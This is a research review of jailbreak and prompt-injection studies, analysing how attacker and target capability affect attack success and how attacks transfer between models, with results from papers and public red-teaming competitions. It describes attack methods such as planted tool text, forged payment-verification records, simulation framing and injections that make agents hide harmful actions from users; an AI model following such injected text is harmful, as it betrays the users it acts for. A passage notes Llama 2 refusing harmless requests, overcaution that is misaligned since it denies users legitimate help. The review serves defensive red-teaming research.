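An attacker's average attack success rate (ASR) rose almost linearly with its exam score. The highest ASR that any attacker achieved against a target fell as the target's score rose, slowly at first and then steeply once the target scored higher than the strongest attacker. ASR also rose with the attacker's capability on a second set of requests, where success rates were higher.

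This result is better supported for attackers than for targets, because all the attackers had been through similar retraining and faced many of the same targets. More capable models also tend to be newer, and their developers may have trained them harder to resist attacks, so the data can't separate the effect of a target's capability from the effect of that training.

A small model can also attack more successfully than a much larger one. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), Phi-3.5-mini succeeded 10–13% of the time against two Llama models, while the much larger Qwen2-72B succeeded about 7% of the time. However, all the models were old, and the attacks tested whether the models' answers were faithful, not whether the models would refuse.

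Panfilov and colleagues turned the pattern into a formula. It uses the logit, which converts a fraction p between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value:

logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

capability gap = logit(attacker's exam score) − logit(target's exam score)

logit(ASR) = k × capability gap + b

Each target has its own fitted values of k and b. The slope k measures how quickly success rises with the attacker's advantage in capability, and the constant b sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable.

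For example, when the target is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.41 on the exam, the fitted values are k = 1.45 and b = −0.43. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, an attacker with its refusals removed, scored 0.62. The gap between the two scores in logits is 0.49 − (−0.36) = 0.85, so logit(ASR) = 1.45 × 0.85 − 0.43 ≈ 0.81, or a predicted ASR of about 69%. The much weaker Vicuna-7B scored 0.21, which gives a gap of −0.96 and a predicted ASR of about 14%.

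The constant varies widely between targets. An attacker as capable as its target would succeed on about 39% of the requests against Llama 3.1 8B, 95% against Qwen2.5-32B and less than 2% against Llama 2 7B.

Llama 2 7B, the two larger Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B do not fit the general trend, because they resisted attackers far more capable than themselves. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 refuses too readily, even turning down some harmless requests, and that Llama 3 8B had adversarial training. Later Llama models fit the trend. A developer can evidently make a weak model hard to jailbreak, though doing so made Llama 2 somewhat less useful.

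### The forecast for human attackers

If success depends on the capability gap, an attacker whose capability stays the same will do worse as targets improve. To apply this to people, Panfilov and colleagues assign a human attacker an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898, leave out the four early Llama models, and use the median curve for the remaining targets. They forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models pass human-level capability.

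The published values for the median curve are k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. In the formula above, these would give an equally capable attacker an ASR of only 31%. That is hard to reconcile with the individual fits in the paper's appendix, where the median constant for the remaining targets is about +1.2, which gives 77%. The most likely explanation is that −0.79 is the capability gap at which half the requests succeed. An equally capable attacker would then succeed on 80% of requests.

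The two readings give different forecasts of how soon people would fall behind. On the likelier reading, the human ASR would be about 51% against a target with an exam score of 0.95 and about 6% against one scoring 0.99. On the literal reading, it would be about 11% and less than 1%. Either way, the forecast depends on small differences between high exam scores. In logits, the step from 0.95 to 0.99 is larger than the step from 0.60 to 0.85, and Panfilov and colleagues had few models near the top of the exam to check the curve against.

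No people took part in the experiment. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their four methods don't cover everything a human attacker might try, and that people who discover a trick reuse it on later requests. Later papers by other researchers, including *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), compare attacker models with people directly.

Public competitions test the forecast with human attackers, and they have shown only a weak link between a model's capability and its robustness. That result may still be consistent with the forecast. On the likelier reading, the forecast ASR for human attackers is 99% against a target with an exam score of 0.60 and 89% against one with a score of 0.85. The curve is nearly flat below human level, so differences in safety training could easily hide the effect of capability. The competitions therefore don't refute the forecast for models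 well beyond human level, but they are evidence against using capability to predict which of today's models will resist people best.

### Current models as attackers

Two studies from 2026 test newer models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three of Anthropic's models with modest open-weight models, versions of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 and 27 billion parameters whose refusals had been removed. The study covers 7,826 harmful requests and counts an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different developers agree that it was.

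Using a whole search per request rather than a single prompt, TAP got harmful replies to 8.5% of the requests on Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% on Claude Fable 5 and 8.8% on Claude Fable 5.1. PAP, which gets no feedback, succeeded on 3.0%, 0.4% and 7.6%, respectively. The capability curve would predict low rates for attackers so much weaker than their targets. The attacks still produced hundreds of harmful replies per model, and more than half of TAP's successes against Fable 5.1 came at the first step of the search.

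The newest model, Fable 5.1, was the least robust, which one would not expect from capability alone. However, Franco used the newer Qwen attacker only against Fable 5.1, so part of the higher success rate against it may be due to a better attacker. Testing that attacker on Fable 5 would settle the matter. The order of the other two models also depends on how often they replied. Fable 5 returned text in only 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When the models did reply, TAP succeeded roughly 10% of the time against each. An empty reply protects against misuse as well as a refusal does, so Fable 5 was still the safer of the two against this attack, though its advantage came from answering less often.

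The strongest attackers appear in a study of prompt injection, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, built 100 scenarios in which a target model uses software tools on a user's behalf. The attacker can plant text in what one tool returns, and succeeds if the target then calls a different tool that has nothing to do with the user's task. The unwanted call need not be harmful. A program checks whether the target made the exact call, which avoids the errors of a judge model.

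Each attacker is a group of 16 copies of one model, which share notes and their best results. Together they can query the target up to 320 times. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each group succeeded within the first 150 queries, with attackers ordered from least to most capable, left to right. Google's models ran without their external defences.

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
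|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 97% | 99% |

The part of Panfilov and colleagues' result that concerns attackers also holds here. Gemini 4 Argon was the best attacker against every target, and the only one of the three attackers to succeed against Gemini 4 Argon at all. It did so in 34% of scenarios when given all 320 queries. When Kurakin and colleagues used other developers' models to attack Gemini 4 Argon, the best of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, succeeded about 3% of the time.

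Capability is a much weaker predictor of the targets' results. Within the Gemini family, the most capable model was by far the most robust. But attacks on the three open-weight targets almost always succeeded, even though those models do well on standard tests of capability. GLM-5.3 scored 54% on a benchmark of finding and exploiting software flaws, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 22%, yet GLM-5.3 was much easier for all three attackers to break. How a developer trains a model to treat outside instructions seems to matter more than how capable the model is. These results are for prompt injection, and the same models might rank differently on resisting harmful requests.

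The study also shows that an attack method can carry over to another model even when the exact wording does not. Before the main tests, the attackers built a store of strategies by attacking an older Gemini model. Each entry describes an approach and gives examples that worked. With the store, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded against another copy of itself in 27% of scenarios, compared with 9% without it. The old strategies made almost no difference to Gemini 4 Argon's success against the same target (66% compared with 65%). But when Gemini 4 Argon started with an empty store and could add to it after each success, it succeeded in 95% of scenarios, because it could use what it had learned in earlier scenarios in later ones.

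## Attacks built on one model and replayed unchanged on others

The adversarial suffixes of 2023 come from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which Andy Zou and colleagues published that July. They computed the suffixes, which looked like gibberish, on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open-weight models. When they tried several suffixes with each request on closed models, at least one worked for about 87% of requests to GPT-3.5, 66% to Google's PaLM 2 and 47% to GPT-4, but only 2% to Claude 2. They suggested that GPT-3.5 might have been so vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT.

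Later researchers had less success. Meade, Patel and Reddy, in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), tried suffixes on 13 open-weight models and found that they transferred inconsistently. Models trained on human preferences were very hard to jailbreak this way, even with suffixes computed on those same models. Cui, Li and colleagues, in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), think suffixes still transfer only to a limited extent, which they attribute to the suffixes' short length and the difficulty of searching through discrete text. Several recent replay experiments use human-readable attacks.

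### Forty scripted conversations

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) makes whole conversations replayable by having an attacker model, Qwen3-8B, write both sides in advance. The target receives the finished script as a single input, so researchers can send the same text to any model.

They searched for scripts that worked on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, allowing up to 100 attempts for each of 50 harmful requests. A judge model scored the replies on the same 0–5 scale that Hagendorff and colleagues used. The researchers then sent 40 scripts that had earned the top score, unchanged, to five closed models.

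| Target | Developer | Replies scoring 4 or 5 | Replies scoring 5 | Complete refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 36 of 40 (90%) | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 28 of 40 (70%) | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 28 of 40 (70%) | 9 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 7 of 40 (18%) | 3 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 6 of 40 (15%) | 2 | 25 |

The gap between Anthropic's models and the others is too large to be chance, even with only 40 attacks. The judge is also unlikely to have caused it, although gpt-oss-120b was both the source model and the judge, and no person checked its scores. The Claude models refused about 25 of the 40 scripts outright, and refusals are easy to recognise. The other models' rates depend more on the judge, because most of their successes scored 4, which means nearly complete instructions. All 40 scripts had scored 5 on the source model,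 and only 5% to 28% of them transferred if success requires a 5.

OpenAI made the source model, so only the results on Google's and Anthropic's models show transfer between developers. The attacks had no visible advantage on OpenAI's GPT-5, where they succeeded exactly as often as on Gemini 3 Flash.

The rates are harder to interpret because Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues give no figures for plain requests to the closed models. On gpt-oss-120b, plain requests never scored 4 or more, but the last message of each script, sent alone, did so for 48% of requests. The attacker had reworded the request in that message, so the rewording may account for much of the effect. It is also unclear where all 40 scripts came from. The main results show top scores for 36 of the 50 requests, and the search stops at the first top score for each request, so it should have produced only 36 top-scoring scripts.

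The 40 scripts were also the best products of a search that allowed up to 5,000 attempts. A real attacker would also discard failures before trying a closed model, so 70% is a reasonable estimate of how well that attacker would do on Gemini 3 Flash, but not of how often jailbreaks transfer in general.

### Attacks that fit their source too closely

*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined readable prompts with the kind of computation that produced the 2023 suffixes. A fine-tuned model first wrote jailbreak prompts for 169 combinations of risk, setting and attack type. The researchers then adjusted part of each prompt numerically on Qwen2.5-14B, converted the result back into text, and replayed it on 45 other models.

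This search had two versions. The "high-value" version looked for strong attacks that were also stable, meaning that small changes to the prompt made little difference to the source model's behaviour. The "safety-sensitivity" version looked for strong attacks where small changes made a large difference. The table compares both with the same prompts before any adjustment.

| Target | Before adjustment | High-value | Safety-sensitivity |
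|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (source) | 16.4% | 71.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 34.1% | 48.3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 34.5% | 29.2% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not reported | 38.2% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | not reported | 25.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not reported | 16.1% | 25.5% |

The high-value attacks did better than the safety-sensitivity attacks on the source model, Qwen2.5-14B, though a second test on that model found a gap of only 6.5 points. The safety-sensitivity attacks did better on all 45 other models. Wu and colleagues suggest that the high-value search overfits, finding prompts that exploit peculiarities of the source model, but they did not test this explanation.

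The success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages about 21% across the two versions. The numerical adjustment's contribution to that rate is unknown, because the prompts were already jailbreaks before the adjustment and there are no figures for the unadjusted prompts on closed models. Among the open-weight targets, the adjustment roughly doubled the average success rate on Llama 3.1 8B and made no difference on GLM-4-9B.

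Attacks that Wu and colleagues optimised directly on OpenChat 3.6, a small open-weight model, succeeded on it 25% of the time on average, while those optimised on Qwen2.5-14B and replayed on OpenChat succeeded 68% of the time. This is hard to explain, because tailoring an attack to its target should help. The search may have worked badly on some models, in which case Qwen2.5-14B may be an unusually good model to search on.

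Overfitting is easier to see in attacks that use images. Some language models accept pictures, and a search can adjust pixels gradually, which is impossible with words. Cui and colleagues computed a single image on Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, and attached it to many harmful requests. An earlier image method had succeeded on 98% of one set of requests on the same source model, but on an average of only 20% on five other open-weight models, which complied with 41% of the same requests without any attack.

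Cui and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving, rotating and resizing the image during the search, penalising fine pixel noise, and rewarding replies with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. Without the constraints on the image, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on the source model and 52% of the time on four other models. With them, it succeeded 82% of the time on the source and 72% on the others.

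Even this image hardly affected the strongest closed models.

| Targets | No attack | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models (average) | 6% | 52% |
| Three small closed models (average) | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% |

The rows use different sets of requests, so percentages can be compared only within a row. The percentages for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are consistent with a test of 50 requests, in which case GPT-5's increase is one extra request.

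The attack also reworded each request, and for some models the rewording accounted for most of the increase in compliance. LLaVA, one of the open-weight targets, complied with 21% of the plain requests in one set and 91% of the reworded ones. Adding the image raised that only to 93%. The image had a much larger effect on the other open-weight models.

### Whether a stronger source produces better attacks

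Cui and colleagues attribute the failure on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the small size of their source model. In their tests on open-weight models, the image transferred better when the source was larger or the target smaller. But they compared only two source sizes, 2 and 7 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether a much larger source would produce an image that works on the strongest models.

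Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also recommend large source models. Before testing closed models, they replayed scripts among four open-weight ones. The table shows the percentage of scripts from each source that scored 4 or 5 on each target.

| Source | Target: Qwen3-8B | Target: Llama 3.1 70B | Target: gpt-oss-20b | Target: gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 64% | 16% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | – | 8% | 6% |
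| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 70% | – | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70% | 46% | 72% | – |

They conclude that attacks found on strong models tend to work on weaker ones, while attacks found on weak models rarely work on the strongest. The second claim is clear from the last column, but the first is doubtful. Scripts from gpt-oss-120b, the most robust of the four models, did worse on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B than scripts from either of the other available sources. They had a large advantage only on gpt-oss-20b, which comes from the same developer and may have the same weaknesses. The rates on Qwen3-8B are also high partly because that model is weak, since it gave harmful replies to about a third of the plain requests.

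A stronger source may help more when an attacker model is learning a general skill. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, to jailbreak other models in conversations of up to five turns. Its method, TRACE, uses reinforcement learning and divides the reward among the attacker's messages. After a successful conversation, TRACE removes each earlier exchange, one at a time, and has the target answer the final message again. If the new reply is much less harmful, the removed message gets more of the reward.

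The trained attacker writes new messages for each target instead of replaying old ones. An attacker trained only on gpt-oss-20b succeeded on 56% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B in a single try, compared with 80% for one trained on Llama itself. When He and colleagues trained an attacker on both targets, it succeeded 91% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, which it had never encountered, compared with 88% for an attacker trained on Qwen2.5-7B.

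The same attacker, given five tries at each request, succeeded on 96.7% of requests against GPT-4o and 93.1% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which are now old models. If the tries were independent, success rates of about 49% and 41% per try would produce those figures.

He and colleagues credit the transfer to training on "stronger and more diverse targets", but their experiment changed strength and diversity together. Training another attacker on two weak targets would show whether diversity alone is enough.

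### Human-written attacks on payment agents

Replay looks much less effective in a study of AI agents that make payments. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) collected prompt injections from a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, in which people tried to talk a bank's AI agent into sending money where its rules did not allow. Uchibeke replayed them in a simulated bank on 14 models from eight developers.

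Of these attacks, 2,809 targeted versions of the agent that could pay only approved recipients. An attack succeeded if money went to anyone else. A program could check this from the agent's actions, without a judge model. The study also evaluated a payment-checking product from a company Uchibeke founded, but the results below are for models running without it.

| Models an attack beat | Replaying only the final message | Replaying all the attacker's messages |
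|---|---|---|
| None | 2,799 attacks | 2,736 attacks |
| One | 10 | 33 |
| Two | 0 | 28 |
| Three | 0 | 8 |
| Four | 0 | 3 |
| Five | 0 | 1 |

At most 83 attacks, or 3%, succeeded against at least one model, and the true number is lower if some attacks succeeded in both forms. No attack succeeded against more than five of the 14 models. Each model received each attack only once in each form, so repeated tries might have produced more successes.

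Unlike the 40 scripts from gpt-oss-120b, these attacks had not been selected because they worked, and the counts give a rough estimate of how much such selection matters. When Uchibeke replayed all the messages, an attack succeeded against a given model about 0.35% of the time. An attack that had succeeded against one model had about a 9% chance of succeeding against any particular other model. Discarding attacks that failed on a first model would therefore have raised the success rate on the next one roughly 27-fold, though most attempts would still have failed.

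That estimate depends heavily on one trick. In 103 of the attacks, which came from only eight contest sessions, the attacker's messages included a forged record showing that the bank had already verified the recipient. These attacks produced 111 of the 130 successes in the full replays. Together they worked on seven models from five developers, including two from OpenAI, but no single attack worked on all seven. None worked on the models from Anthropic, Google or Meta.

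The attacker's goal also affects how far an attack appears to transfer. In the most restrictive version of the agent, 809 of 1,293 prompts led all 14 models to pay the approved recipient. The agent's rules allowed such payments, so Uchibeke does not count them as successful attacks. Counting every payment as a success would have shown almost universal transfer from the same replies.

In another version, the agent had no authority to make payments but was instructed to use the payment tool anyway and told that a separate guard would intercept the call. When Uchibeke replayed all the messages without the guard, 386 of 853 attacks beat at least one model, and 13 of them beat thirteen models. The attacks could transfer widely because the instructions already pushed every model towards the forbidden action.

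A jailbreak that seeks harmful information is easier in one respect than an attack on a payment agent, because many different replies count as success, while the payment agent must take a specific kind of action. This may partly explain the low rates in APort Vault, but its models, attackers and selection of attacks also differ from those in the jailbreak studies, so the effect of the goal alone has not been measured.

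### Using transfer to build a benchmark

Selection makes it harder to estimate how often attacks transfer, but it is useful for building tests. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) run existing attack methods on a small group of development models to create a large pool of prompts. An algorithm then selects the prompts that work best on those models, and these become a fixed benchmark for other models.

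The method relies on transfer, because prompts that worked only on the development models would make a useless benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tested the prompts on 13 models not used to select them, including closed and newer models. The prompts remained effective on these models and were more effective than those in existing safety benchmarks.

Every model receives the same text, so the benchmark avoids the uneven effort of running a new search on each target. Once developers have trained against the old prompts, researchers can repeat the process with newer attacks and development models. But the results depend on which development models are chosen, because a model that shares their weaknesses will look less safe than one with different but equally serious weaknesses. A high success rate on the held-out models shows only that the selection worked, because the benchmark leaves out the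 prompts that failed during development.

### Thirty attack methods under the same conditions

Even without replay, researchers can make attacks easier to compare by using the same requests and judge throughout. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites two published methods, one with a success rate of 82.2% on GPT-4 and the other with 88.0% on GPT-4o. The tests also used different sets of requests, so the figures do not show which method is better.

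Fang and colleagues used language models to turn 30 published attacks into programs that run in a common system. They first ran the programs under the conditions of the original papers, and the success rates differed from the published ones by 0.26 percentage points on average. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in that average, so individual attacks may have differed by more. They then ran all 30 attacks on ten target models, using the same set of requests and GPT-4o as the judge.

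Success rates on GPT-5.1 still ranged from 0% to 94% depending on the attack, with an average of 29.5%. The choice of attacks could also change which model looked safer. GPT-5.1 looked far more robust than GPT-4 against methods that revise their prompts using the target's replies, which succeeded 26.8% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 71.5% on GPT-4. But methods that generate many independent variants succeeded slightly more often on GPT-5.1 (50.9%) than on GPT-4 (45.0%).

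Fang and colleagues used a common system but kept each attack's published settings. At least one method had up to 20 attempts at each request, while others produced a single prompt. The number of attempts may therefore explain part of the difference between attacks, but it cannot explain why the same method does well on one model and badly on another.

The sharpest contrast was between two OpenAI models. Three of the 30 methods present a request in formal notation, such as computer code. On average, they succeeded 65.2% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. An attacker who replayed only the attacks that worked on gpt-oss-120b would have discarded nearly all of the formal-notation attacks and missed one of GPT-5.1's main weaknesses.

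## Public competitions: how far human-written attacks transfer

Uchibeke replayed human-written attacks without first selecting the ones that worked, and few of them worked on any model. Two much larger competitions have produced thousands of attacks that worked on at least one model. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for their developers, ran both on its public website, Arena, where people win money by breaking models whose names they can't see. Researchers then replayed many of the successful attacks on other developers' models.

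### The 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition, which ran for a month in March and April 2025. Participants attacked 22 models from eight developers in 44 simulated jobs. In one, the model acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker had to obtain another patient's records. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded, including repeated successes against every model.

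Participants could attack directly, as the agent's user, or by indirect prompt injection. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time on average and direct ones 5.7%. These averages are per session, so they aren't comparable with the 3.4%, which is per attempt. The gap was widest for forbidden actions such as unauthorised payments, where indirect attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time and direct ones 4.2%.

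When Zou and colleagues replayed attacks from one model on the others, they found three patterns:

- Attacks that had beaten more robust models tended to work on less robust ones.
- Models from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to fall to the same attacks.
- Less robust models were vulnerable to attacks from almost any source.

In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the results, Zou said that 15–50% of attacks work across different models.

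### The 2026 competition on hidden instructions

The second competition covered only indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). In each of the 41 scenarios, the model acted as a programmer, a computer operator or an assistant with software tools, and the attacker controlled one piece of text that the model read.

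In most scenarios, the model had to carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user. For example, an email assistant had to mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program usually checked the action, and a judge model scored the reply.

The ASR per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the two main rounds and Opus in 13 of them. The number of people attacking each model doesn't explain the difference, since most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

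Neither competition found that capability reliably predicts robustness. In 2025, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates (ASR), while GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o but not much more robust. In 2026, the correlation between ASR and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so more capable models could be considerably more robust or slightly less robust. Within the Claude family, ASR did fall as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5.

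### The replay of 2,679 successful attacks

Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on all 13 models and on two others, except that they left four models that can't read images out of the computer-operator scenarios.

| Attacks found on | Number | Success on other models | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 |
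|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% | at least 50% (rerun) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% | at least 12% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | over 10%, except on Opus | 1–5% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 25–64% on the more vulnerable models, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% |

The 0% for Qwen3 VL means that none of its 276 attacks worked on Opus, or possibly one, if the figure is rounded.

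Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, concludes that attackers who crack the most robust model "likely crack everything". That is plausible for someone with several such attacks, but individual attacks failed on other models 19% to 56% of the time, depending on the model. Starting with the most robust model is also an inefficient way to attack a single target. About one attempt in 200 beat Opus, the most robust model, so even if 81% of those successes also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, only about 0.4% of the original attempts would have beaten both. Attacking Gemini directly succeeded 8.5% of the time. Starting with the most robust model makes sense mainly for an attacker who wants to reach many models or can't test on the target.

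### How to read a transfer matrix

Researchers usually present such results as a transfer matrix, with a row for each source model and a column for each target. Each cell gives the share of attacks that had worked on the source and also worked on the target. The diagonal cells, where source and target are the same model, show how often a successful attack worked again on that model.

Many attacks failed when they were rerun. The share that worked again was 50% or more for the Claude and GPT models, about the same as for weak models such as Qwen3 VL, which implies that it was lower for some of the other models. An attack entered the benchmark after working once, and because models' replies vary from run to run, some had worked by luck.

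Suppose participants send 1,000 attacks to a model. Twenty are reliable and work 80% of the time, and the other 980 work 2% of the time. About 16 of the reliable attacks and 20 of the others will succeed. If researchers rerun those 36 on the same model, about 13 will work again, giving a diagonal cell of 37%. A second model with exactly the same vulnerabilities would also score 37%, although nothing was lost in the transfer. The right baseline for each cell is therefore the diagonal cell in its row, not 100%.

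For the attacks found on Opus, some of the gap between 44–81% and 100% must come from attacks that didn't work reliably even on Opus. But unreliability can't explain why attacks transferred from Opus to Qwen3 VL and not from Qwen3 VL to Opus, because attacks on the two models succeeded at similar rates when rerun.

A target's overall score also includes attacks that had already beaten that target. About 67 attacks, or 2.5% of the benchmark, worked on Opus. At least 22 of those were among the 44 that had already beaten it, and at least 18 were among the 150 found on Sonnet 4.5. Of the remaining 2,485 attacks, about 1% worked on Opus.

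### Deeper flaws or simply stronger attacks

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models rely on simpler tricks.

The same asymmetry would appear if attacks differed only in strength. Suppose that the strongest 500 of 1,000 attacks beat a weak model and the strongest 50 beat a robust one. All 50 attacks that beat the robust model also beat the weak one, but only 10% of those that beat the weak model beat the robust one. Test designers use a formula of this kind for pupils and exam questions, and it needs just one number for each attack and one for each model:

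logit(chance of success) = strength of the attack − resistance of the model

The chance element in this formula would also explain why attacks from Opus sometimes fail on weaker models.

Differences in overall ASR make some asymmetry unavoidable. If participants had tried the same attacks on Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attacks that worked on both would count as transfers in either direction. Attacks succeeded 17 times as often on Gemini, so these shared attacks would make up a 17 times smaller share of the successes on Gemini than of those on Opus. A transfer rate of 60% from Opus to Gemini would then imply a rate of about 3.5% from Gemini to Opus.

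The actual rates from weaker models to Opus were mostly lower than this reasoning predicts, but the way the attacks were collected could account for that. Someone attacking a weak model has no reason to write a stronger attack once something works. Also, all the attacks on Opus come from the minority of scenarios in which anyone broke it, which were probably the easier ones, while attacks on weak models come from nearly all the scenarios. The limit of nine attacks per scenario widened this difference by removing many attacks on weak models from easy scenarios and keeping those from hard ones.

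Researchers could separate the two explanations by running each attack many times on every model. If strength is all that matters, an attack that reliably beats Opus should also reliably beat every weaker model in the same scenario. Finding some attacks that reliably beat Opus but reliably fail on a weaker model would show that the models have different weaknesses.

Researchers could also match attacks from Opus and Qwen3 VL that come from the same scenarios and succeed equally often on a few reference models, then try both sets on new models. If the Opus attacks still succeeded more often, they would have some advantage that a single measure of strength misses. That result would not identify a deeper flaw, and finding one might require looking at models' internal representations.

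A single scale of overall strength doesn't quite explain the existing results. In 2025, models from the same developer shared weaknesses, which such a scale doesn't predict. In 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the easiest model to break in the competition but not in the replay, where 45% of the attacks worked on it, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL and 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. A model's resistance depends partly on the kind of task. Gemini was especially weak when it operated a computer, with an ASR of 16.2%, compared with 8.9% when it used software tools.

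These departures show that models have their own weaknesses. The simplest explanation for most of the asymmetry is that attacks on robust models are stronger, and the departures don't show that those attacks exploit something deeper.

### Attack types shared between developers

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attacks into 27 types, then checked the list by hand. The most successful type overall imitated a model's own reasoning, and it was among the three most successful against OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and the open-weight models. This is some evidence against the idea that robust and vulnerable models fail in different ways. But most types had an ASR of 3–4%, so an attack's type is a weak predictor of whether it will work.

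Dziemian and colleagues also looked for groups of nearly identical texts that had worked in at least three scenarios, and called these groups universal attacks. The largest group had 63 texts, which presented the situation as a simulation and together covered 21 scenarios and nine models. The word "universal" fits the shared template better than the individual texts, because the count doesn't show that any one text worked on all nine models. Other groups imitated official rules or assigned the model a new mode of behaviour.

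Zou and colleagues give a clearer example from 2025, a template in which an attacker only has to replace the harmful request. It got three Gemini models to break the rules for 45–58% of the target behaviours, and models from Meta and Cohere to do so for 33%.

### Limits of the competition data

With only 44 attacks on Opus, a transfer rate of 44% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points even if the attacks were independent. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the successful attacks in the competition. One person wrote all 63 texts in the largest group of near-identical attacks. If a few people also wrote most of the attacks on Opus, the results partly measure how well those people's favourite methods transfer.

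Participants could also take an attack that had worked on one model and adapt it for another. The "source" of an attack is therefore a model on which it succeeded, but not necessarily the one on which it was developed. A participant who tried ideas on easy models first and then used the successful ones against Opus would have selected for transfer before the replay began. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that reuse may have inflated the transfer rates.

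"Human-written" is also a loose description of these attacks. In an interview published by Gray Swan, an Arena participant said that Claude had written a prompt of more than 4,200 words for one of their jailbreaks. The results therefore show what people can do with whatever tools they choose. This matters for interpreting the work of Wallace and colleagues, who run GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, on scenarios from the competition.

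The attackers in 2026 had unusually good access, since they could read the whole conversation that preceded their text and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues also had developers switch off additional filters, and they regard the resulting success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Ten of the 13 models ran without the step-by-step reasoning that many products use, which may have made some of them easier to break. In the replay, 35% of attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it.

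The 2026 competition also tested only prompt injection, not whether models refuse harmful requests. The 2025 challenge included requests for prohibited content, and direct attacks of that kind succeeded 4.8% of the time, but Zou and colleagues don't report separate transfer rates for them. So neither competition shows how often human-written jailbreaks, in the narrow sense, transfer between developers' models.

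### Who received the attacks

Gray Swan gave each participating developer the 2026 attacks that had beaten its own models or open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received the full set. The public received the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that had failed on every closed model. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own security tests.

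This arrangement limits misuse and keeps some attacks out of developers' training data, so the benchmark remains a fair test. But it also means the attacks most likely to transfer are among the least widely shared. The attacks that beat Opus 4.5 went to Anthropic and the two government bodies, although they worked on other developers' models 44% to 81% of the time. The 95 public attacks are of little use for studying transfer to closed models, because Gray Swan chose attacks that had failed to transfer.

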